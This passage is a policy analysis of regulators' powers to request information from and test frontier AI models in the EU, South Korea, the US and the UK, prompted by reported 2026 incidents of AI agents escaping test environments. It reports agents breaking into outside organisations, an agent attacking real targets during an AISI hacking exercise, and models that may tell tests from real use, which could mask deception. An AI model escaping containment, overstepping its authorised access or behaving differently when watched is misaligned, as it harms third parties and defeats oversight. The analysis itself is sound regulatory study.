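The August requests followed several incidents in which AI models entered outside computer systems during security tests. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Google reported a similar case in September.

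OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission before they told the public. On 31 July, officials said the companies would send more information and the Commission would see whether to follow up "more formally", according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect two days later, and it sent the requests about three weeks after that.

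Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic as an investigation into the hacking. The AI Office had found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to a summary of the Euronews article in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The safety questions, however, went to about ten companies and covered general security practices, so the incidents probably prompted the questions but were only part of their subject.

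### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The models were still in testing when they entered the outside systems, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an AI agent into service. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, have also warned that its rules do not cover development and testing.

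The Commission has offered two arguments in reply. One is its established view that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks covers a model's whole life. It repeated this view to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. The argument is weaker for a prototype that never leaves the company than for a model that the developer later releases in the EU.

The other argument depends on the effects of an escape. A Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Regnier has also said that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the internal market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

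The comparison makes sense as policy, since the victim of a hack suffers the same harm whether or not the model was on sale, but its legal basis is weaker. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around terms such as "placing on the market", and that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing. The exemption helps the Commission somewhat, because it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A court would have to decide whether a test becomes a real-world test when the model breaks out of a simulation by accident.

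The duty to report serious incidents is also disputed. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

The dispute matters less for information requests than it would for a fine. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the EU market and must protect them properly, so the AI Office can ask how each company contains its models during tests, on the ground that the answer bears on the security of the models it has released. A company with nothing on the EU market would have a much better case for refusing. If the Commission tried to fine a company for the escape itself, the company could raise the dispute by asking the Court of Justice to cancel the fine.

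### South Korea and the United States

South Korea's AI Basic Act makes the Ministry of Science and ICT responsible for both receiving companies' reports and requesting further information. Article 32 requires companies to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI systems above the country's compute threshold, set up a way of monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the ministry. If the ministry finds or suspects a breach, or receives a complaint, Article 40 allows it to demand materials from the company or send officials to inspect its records on site.

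The ministry can therefore follow up a report that seems incomplete. It needs more reason to send a request than the Commission, which can do so without suspecting anything, but it can also inspect a developer's premises. Article 91 gives the Commission no right to enter them. Article 75a lets the AI Office enter premises when it investigates certain AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own model, but only if the premises are in the EU. Most frontier developers presumably keep their training records outside the EU.

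South Korea's maximum fine is much smaller, at 30 million won (roughly $20,000) in the law as passed. It applies to a company that ignores an order to stop or correct a breach, and the law sets no separate fine for failing to hand over materials. The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year, until January 2027 or later, during which it would impose no fines. A large developer that refused to answer during this period would mainly risk bad publicity and a worse relationship with the ministry.

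US federal agencies have no specific power to demand information about frontier models, but they can use their general powers. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. The FTC had already confirmed that it was investigating AI companies over possible harm to consumers. It has to connect its questions to the laws it enforces, which would be easy for a chatbot that misled its users but harder for a model that no consumer has used.

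### Knowing what to ask

A request for information is the most flexible legal route to a developer's own records. Officials can ask about anything relevant, at any time, and send follow-up requests, whereas a notification contains a few items fixed in advance and a Model Report follows a set outline. Officials can also ask ten companies the same question and compare the answers, as the AI Office did in August.

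The flexibility is most useful for training compute, because officials know what makes up the total. If a developer reported an implausibly low total for its chips, such as the 9 × 10^24 FLOP in the earlier example, the AI Office could ask what speed the chips achieved, which other jobs they ran, and how much computation went into synthetic data. Each answer would help show whether the model had passed 10^25 FLOP and whether the developer should have notified the Commission, so the developer would struggle to argue that the questions were unnecessary.

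Questions about capabilities are harder to write. If officials ask whether the model stayed below the company's threshold for biological risk, the developer in the earlier example can truthfully reply that it did, based on its single-attempt score. If they ask for the results at every number of attempts the company tried, they may learn that the model crosses the threshold when given ten attempts. Someone at the AI Office has to know that the number of attempts can change the result in order to ask for this.

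Officials could try to make up for their limited knowledge with very broad requests, such as one for all test results of any kind. But additional information must be necessary for judging compliance, and the broader the request, the harder it is to justify every item. Broad requests also give officials a lot to read. The AI Office employs about 125 people, according to The New Indian Express, and Benifei considers this far too few.

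Regulators can ask a broad question about events without making it vague. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident in May, when its models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The AI Office knew about the incident by then and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be for a developer to have to report it, so the failure to report may reflect a disagreement about the threshold. Officials could avoid that disagreement by asking each developer to list every time in the past year that one of its models reached a system outside its test environment, however minor the incident. This is worth asking because, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, the experts on the scientific panel have told Virkkunen that many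 incidents may be going unreported.

People outside the AI Office can also help it decide what to request. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure tool through which people who work with developers can report possible violations, and a separate channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. An engineer who knew that the ten-attempt results existed could mention them in a report. Officials could then request the document by title, which would make it much harder for the developer to leave out.

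Even a good answer may go out of date quickly. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a developer can say it has fixed a problem, or has shut down the model and now uses a different one. Officials would then have to ask again about the new model.

Article 91 covers documents and information and does not mention new experiments. If the developer never ran its test with ten attempts, the AI Office could question whether the developer had met its duty to evaluate the model properly, but someone would have to run the test for the Office to learn the score.

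## Compelling access to a model in order to test it

When a developer has never run a test, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office demand access to the model and run the test itself, or have independent experts run it.

### Two grounds for an evaluation

Article 92, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives two grounds for testing a model. The AI Office may test any general-purpose model to check whether its developer complies with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 was insufficient. It may also test a model with systemic risk to investigate such risks at EU level, and in that case it does not have to request information first.

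Under the compliance ground, a developer could argue that its information was sufficient because it had answered in full. In the worked example, officials would ask for the ten-attempt scores and the developer would truthfully reply that it had none. The better reading is probably that information is insufficient whenever officials still cannot tell whether the developer complied, even if the developer held nothing back. The systemic-risk ground avoids this argument, so the AI Office will probably prefer it for frontier models.

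The article lets the AI Office investigate systemic risks "in particular" after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, which suggests that the Office can also act without one. The panel's rules on EUR-Lex require at least a simple majority for such an alert because of the consequences it could have for the developer.

Before evaluating a model on either ground, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states. The Board cannot veto the evaluation. Before requesting access, the AI Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards. This could help officials decide what to ask for. For instance, if they learned that the developer kept a version of the model without safety training, they could request that version.

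### What the Commission can demand

A request for access must state much the same things as a request for information, plus the reasons for seeking access. The European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 adds the practical details. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Under the regulation, the Commission's decision must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access. It may also set minimum standards for the model's performance, latency (the delay before it responds) and throughput (how much text it can process in a given time).

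Throughput can determine whether a test is feasible. Suppose officials want to give a model ten attempts at each of 500 tasks, and each attempt takes 100,000 tokens. The test would need 500 million tokens, which would take about six days at 1,000 tokens per second but 116 days at 50 tokens per second, a speed that is quick enough for one person chatting.

The regulation lists the kinds of access that the Commission may request:

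- an API
- internal access
- source code
- the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the state of the system while it is running

Access may include everything the developer's employees have, and the wording does not limit it to that. Employee access is a useful yardstick because a developer can hardly call a tool impractical if its own researchers use it every day. But employees have different levels of access, and presumably few can copy the weights. The access must also suit the evaluation's objectives, so a developer could object if officials asked for the weights just to run a multiple-choice test.

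The developer must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. This seems to rule out strict rate limits, and safety filters that block questions officials want to ask.

### What testers can learn from each kind of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into black-box, grey-box and white-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers material about the model and how its developer made it. The two works place some of the boundaries between levels differently. The table uses Charnock and colleagues' definitions for the first three levels and matches each level to the EU regulation's list.

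| Level | What the tester gets | Closest items in the EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers, sometimes with its reasoning or with safeguards off | API |
| Grey-box | Also the probabilities of possible answers, some internal values, and fine-tuning on chosen data | API with extra functions, internal access |
| White-box | Full access to the model's internal workings | Weights, system state |
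| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, logs | Source code only |

Black-box access would be enough to settle the dispute about attempts in the worked example. The ordinary product might refuse every laboratory question and score 0%. A "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, would show the true success rate of 10% per attempt, or about 65% with ten attempts. Testers can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to help them tell a refusal from a lack of ability.

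But the tester needs enough tasks to show whether the model is above the company's threshold of 50%. With only 20 tasks, a true rate of 65% could easily be measured as anywhere between 44% and 86%. With 100 tasks, the range narrows to about 56% to 74%. That takes 1,000 attempts, and Charnock and colleagues warn that the rate limits on commercial products may stop testers from collecting enough results.

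The main weakness of black-box testing is that a model's score depends on which prompts and tools the tester thinks to use, and nobody can try every possible input. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour).

Grey-box access makes rare answers easier to find. Suppose a model gives the correct one-word answer to a dangerous question 1 time in 1,000. A tester who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of never seeing it, but one who can see the model's probabilities needs only a single query to learn how likely that answer is. This matters if a malicious user could ask thousands of times and would recognise the right answer.

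Grey-box testers can also fine-tune the model on their own data to see whether a little training brings out a hidden ability. This gives a more reliable upper estimate of what the model can do. It is especially useful if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, since anyone could then fine-tune it.

White-box access lets testers work with activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way to an answer, and with gradients, which show how small changes in the model's numbers would affect its output. A tester can alter the activations directly instead of searching for a prompt that produces some behaviour. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which such methods uncovered dangerous capabilities that ordinary questioning had missed.

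Testers can also look for patterns in a model's activations that are associated with lying or honesty. This might help when a model can tell a test from real use. Apollo Research, which evaluates models, cautioned that the low rates of deception it had found in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 might reflect this ability. Methods based on activations are far from infallible, because a pattern associated with lying in one set of examples may mean something else in another.

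Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for significant jumps in capability and white-box access for step changes. This seems a sensible way for the Commission to decide what access is appropriate, although officials may not know which kind of model they have until they test it.

Testers also need time. The Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they do not have time to design new tests, build suitable software around the model or repeat failed runs. The implementing regulation sets no minimum or maximum length for an evaluation.

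### Secrecy on both sides

Deeper access lets a careless or dishonest tester do more damage. A grey-box tester may be able to work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities the model returns. Someone with a helpful-only version could use it to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and records of who opened which file.

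A copy of the weights is the most sensitive thing the Commission could request, because nobody can recall it after a leak. At 16 bits per parameter, the trillion weights in the worked example take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Running the model requires much more hardware, with at least 25 chips of 80 gigabytes each needed to hold it in memory. Testers can do a lot of grey-box and even white-box work through a specially built API while the weights stay on the developer's servers, so the Commission should seldom need its own copy.

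But a developer could watch a test that runs on its own servers, learn which dangers officials suspected, and later train the model on their questions. The implementing regulation therefore lets the Commission require the developer to disable any logging of the Commission's access, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, an earlier draft would have let the Commission require developers to "disable and remove" such measures.

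Developers can fairly object to this rule because they use the same logs to catch intruders, and without them it would be much harder to tell whether a tester's account had been stolen. A developer with no record of the test would also struggle to dispute the result. As a compromise, the Commission could keep its own complete log and show the developer the relevant parts if the result led to a case.

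### What access could add on training compute

Testing a model's behaviour reveals little about its training compute, as the errors in Epoch AI's estimates of compute from benchmark scores suggest. The weights and source code are much more informative.

Officials with access to the weights could count the parameters and see whether the model has a mixture-of-experts design. If they also had the code that runs the model, they could work out how many parameters are active for each token, the number missing from the Model Documentation Form.

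The formula also requires the number of training tokens, which cannot be determined from the weights. It might be calculated from the settings in the training code. For example, 1.3 million training steps with 20 million tokens in each would give a total of 26 trillion. But the settings only record what the developer planned, whereas training logs would record what happened, including the number of chips, their speed, interruptions, repeated runs and, for reinforcement learning, the attempts that the developer threw away.

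It is doubtful that Article 92 covers those logs. It gives the Commission access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and the implementing regulation refers to access to all the elements of the model that are necessary for the evaluation. The Commission could argue that it needs the logs to check whether a developer should have notified it, and that employees can read them. The developer could answer that a log is a record about the model, not an element of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* also treats logs as separate from the model. Officials would do better to request the logs as documents under Article 91.

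Officials probably can't demand access to the training cluster, since the regulation mentions only the infrastructure "used for hosting" the model. By the time of an evaluation, the developer might also have returned the training chips, if they were rented, or started another run on them. With access to the hosting infrastructure, officials could still learn how much computation the model uses to answer a question.

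### Who may do the testing

The Commission can appoint outside experts in three ways. It can publish a call for applications and keep a standing list of those it selects, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire evaluators under the EU's ordinary rules on public contracts.

To judge whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a developer. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier evaluations the expert did for the Commission. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. A strict ban on recent contracts might have excluded much of the field, because the people with the most experience testing frontier models often gained it by working with the companies that make them.

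Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain suitable security throughout their appointment. The developer may object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may end the appointment if the developer's objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria, or if the expert's independence or security later comes into serious doubt.

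### Whether the power works before release

Testing is most useful before a model is released, when the developer can still fix problems or withhold the model. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models at that stage. But lawyers cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* think that the Act does not cover testing because of its research exemption.

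If the exemption in Article 2(8) covers everything that happens to an unreleased model, the provider has no obligations for the Commission to check before release, so the Commission has no reason to demand access.

On the other hand, Article 92 itself does not limit evaluations to released models, and the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies during development. Officials would have difficulty enforcing that duty if they always had to wait for release before testing a model. This seems the stronger argument for a model that the developer has notified and plans to sell in the EU, though no court has ruled on it.

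OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* argues that using a model internally can itself count as placing it on the market, because the Act covers supply for use "in the course of a commercial activity". The EU's deforestation law defines the same phrase to include use in a trader's own business, and the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models give use for "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. On this reading, the AI Office could test a model months before customers saw it.

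But the commentary would still exclude testing before any internal use, as well as models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. A company that used a model only to help design its successor would probably claim the research exception. Yet a regulator would particularly want to examine an unreleased model that speeds up AI research.

The Commission's assurance that it will not enforce the Act in the testing phase may also be narrower than it sounds. People familiar with its plans say the summer's incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. If officials took that view in a case, they would have a reason to test unreleased models too.

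The implementing regulation also allows the Commission to order interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market", even before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if the evidence on its face shows an infringement.

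This may support the view that the Commission can act before release, but it could also refer to stopping further sales of a model already on the market, because "made available" covers every supply of a model, not just the first. In any case, an implementing regulation cannot extend the scope of the Act. If the Act does cover the model, the two powers would work well together, since a bad test result could provide the evidence for a temporary ban.

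Even on the broadest reading, the Commission would have little time to test a model before release. The developer in the worked example has about 60 days between the end of its main training run and release. An evaluation of 20 business days would take up four weeks of that. The Commission would also have to consult the Board, write the decision and give the developer time to set up access, and the model would keep changing during post-training. If the Commission first had to send a request for information and find the answer insufficient, it would probably finish after the release. A developer could cause further delay by refusing access, because the Commission can fine it but cannot seize the model.

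### The AI Office's preparations

The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to a September 2026 report by the German trade site etailment, citing the technology outlet Heise. The Commission would not say which models it planned to test.

Officials need secure environments for testing. In October, Virkkunen told the scientific panel about incidents in which AI agents had got out of control. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that independent organisations that evaluate models were among those responsible, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. An official who tested a model's hacking skills with its safeguards off would face the same containment problem that the companies had failed to solve.

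The European Commission announced in August that the AI Office had also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, a role that includes model testing and evaluation. The scientific panel has 60 members, most of them academics, who serve renewable 24-month terms. It held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October, according to the Commission's page on the panel. The Commission does not appear to have published a list of the experts or contractors who would carry out tests under Article 92.

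The Commission does not appear to have opened an evaluation either. In early December a spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies. Stanciuc (2026) reported the same on 6 December in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Such proceedings can lead to a fine but do not require a test, and the Commission can order a test without opening them.

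The replies may give it a reason to do so. The AI Office had sent the two companies further questions about the number of incidents and which had happened in Europe. In an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the office sent these questions in early November, while Bloomberg's sources said October. Virkkunen also said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

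If a company does not know the answer, asking it again will not help much. A test could show whether the current model still tries to leave its test environment, but officials would need the company's logs to reconstruct what an agent did in July.

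## Testing models before release by voluntary agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a smaller American body have tested many frontier models, some before release. Neither has the power to demand access, so both rely on agreements that developers can refuse. In June 2026 President Trump extended this approach with an executive order on testing AI models for their hacking ability.

### The order of 2 June 2026

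The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a framework for developers to volunteer their models for testing.

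A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early partly to help protect critical infrastructure from attack.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, which may come before the public release. Some news reports count them back from the public release instead. In the worked example, the developer releases its model to the public on day 150. If it gives the model to partners on day 130, the government could start testing on day 100, ten days after the main training run ends.

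The order states that it does not authorise any licensing or pre-clearance requirement. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the order does not specify what happens to a developer that declines.

According to the same law firm, an earlier draft would have asked developers for up to 90 days of access. Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly because he thought it would hold back American companies competing with Chinese ones. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders had called him beforehand. Sacks wrote on X around that time that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", according to CGTN (2026).

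The shorter period matters in practice to testers. Thirty days include about 21 working days, just over the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most outside evaluations. Ninety days would have included about 64.

The order does not mention training compute. The NSA's threshold depends on capability, so it could cover a very efficient model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would probably fall outside the EU's notification duty. Keeping the benchmark secret also makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass it. But it means the developer can only guess whether its model is covered, and the government cannot find out until the developer contacts it.

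The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities. The model in the worked example crosses its developer's threshold on laboratory-planning tasks when it gets ten attempts at each, but the order would not cover it if its cyber capabilities were mediocre.

### A framework that few people have read

The agencies finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August, an official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials presented the framework to a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

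The White House decided not to publish the document. Companies at the meeting could not photograph it, so they have had to work partly from memory. Outsiders know about it through leaks, mainly to Axios.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define which capabilities or risks qualify. During the 30-day review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the planned release. Testing a near-final version makes the results more likely to apply to the released product, but leaves the developer less time to fix any problems the testers find.

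The framework excludes open models, whose developers publish the weights. This seems a serious gap, because testing before release matters most when nobody can recall the model afterwards.

Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026) adds that the framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release. Companies were also still unsure whom to contact, who would review their models and which models counted as new frontier models. One source said the government's definition amounted to telling companies they would know such a model when they made one.

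On the same day, 28 advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some parts may have to stay confidential. It argues that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could favour them over smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needs to see it to write good laws. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that companies left out of the briefings will not volunteer, because they know too little about the terms.

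The companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as participants. The government does not appear to have published a list of the models it has reviewed under the framework.

Several reviews took place before the framework existed. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 launched on 9 July, and that Google gave the government early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber. In August OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate its next model, Astra, before release.

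Anthropic had less choice. In June the government put the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which effectively took them off the market. The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again.

### The American testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had been testing models by agreement before the June order. OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements with the government in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026.

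According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the May agreements provide for tests both before and after release, and developers may supply versions with some or all safeguards removed. CAISI's work also extends beyond hacking. OpenAI reports in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that the centre has evaluated the company's models for their abilities in chemistry and biology.

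As an example of such cooperation, the same post reports that in 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The flaws could have let a skilled attacker take over a user's session, and CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time. CAISI had received early access to the product but found the flaws by attacking the released version, which customers were already using.

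CAISI has few resources for this work. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story published by América TeVé. CAISI hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had only an acting director since then.

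The public now learns less from CAISI's tests. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited by Gizmodo. In August, members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped.

In the autumn the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump told agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties might bring the centre more influence and money.

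In October the centre, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation, described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They cover agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' controls, and one is to notify the government. A developer would break no rule by not reporting an escape from a test environment, but it could report one to the US government without first settling whether the law covers a model in testing, a question that has troubled the EU.

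### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

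The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies and the White House agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards and will "aim" for the board committee to meet to review its compliance.

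The Accord may improve how companies supervise themselves, but it gives the government little new information. Under the terms described in Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the auditors report to the company's own board committee, and the government does not appoint them. Officials would have no obvious right to read the audit reports. The Accord also does not prescribe a common method of testing, so two companies could pass their audits after very different examinations.

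### Bills in Congress

Congress does not appear to have made testing compulsory, but Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed doing so in September 2025 in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Their bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme before release, and would fine those that did not at least $1 million a day.

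Other proposals would keep testing voluntary. The U.S. Senate bill S. 3952, as introduced, has a section on AI standards, evaluation tools and testbeds whose heading begins with "Voluntary". As of September 2026, Congress had not passed a law defining an AI incident or setting out how companies should report one, according to Axios.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

The British government set up AISI in 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI. It is a research organisation with no statutory power to demand a model or fine a developer. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes AISI's testing before release as "currently voluntary", but says AISI's role is more institutionalised than that of its American counterpart.

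By late 2025 AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government (2025) says that AISI has the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body and helps companies fix weaknesses before their systems are widely used.

AISI publishes much more than CAISI now does, including evaluations of individual models, testing software and reports on its own mistakes. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

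One of those mistakes happened on 28 July, when AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that in ten of those runs, or about 8%, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. Both were versions that the companies do not sell. Developers that lend such versions to testers have to trust the testers' security as well as their discretion. On 1 October AISI described the changes it had made to its test environment and the work still to do.

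### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of Zero Energy, its hardest hacking test so far. The test simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with help from the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. Unlike AISI's earlier tests, it had no planted way in.

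The models had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems without human help. AISI tested three OpenAI models. The table combines figures from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
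|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

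Twelve successes in a row are enough to show that the result was not a fluke. If the model's true success rate in this test were 78%, it would have only about a 5% chance (0.78^12) of doing this, so the rate is probably higher than 78%, at least under the same conditions.

Several of those conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so customers using the public versions should find it harder to get the same help. The simulated network had automated protection but no security staff or AI system responding to the intrusion. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest software updates.

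The models had another advantage because a setup error gave them more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. The test therefore measured what they could do starting from inside the network, and is much weaker evidence of whether they could get in from outside. AISI plans to correct the error and test both starting points.

The fictional company was also unusual in having a small network, no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations now rely on. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the National Cyber Security Centre's warning that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But the centre also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

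AISI regards the results as a minimum. Better software around the models, a larger budget or a human directing them might have improved their performance. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which could matter more in practice than what they can do alone.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian. Once a model passes a test every time, the test can show how much more capable the next model is only by comparing time and cost. A dozen runs cost only about $2,000 at the median price. The main expense is hiring people who can build such a simulation, and then a harder one a few months later, which will be difficult for an agency with CAISI's budget.

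### How the test bears on OpenAI's own rating

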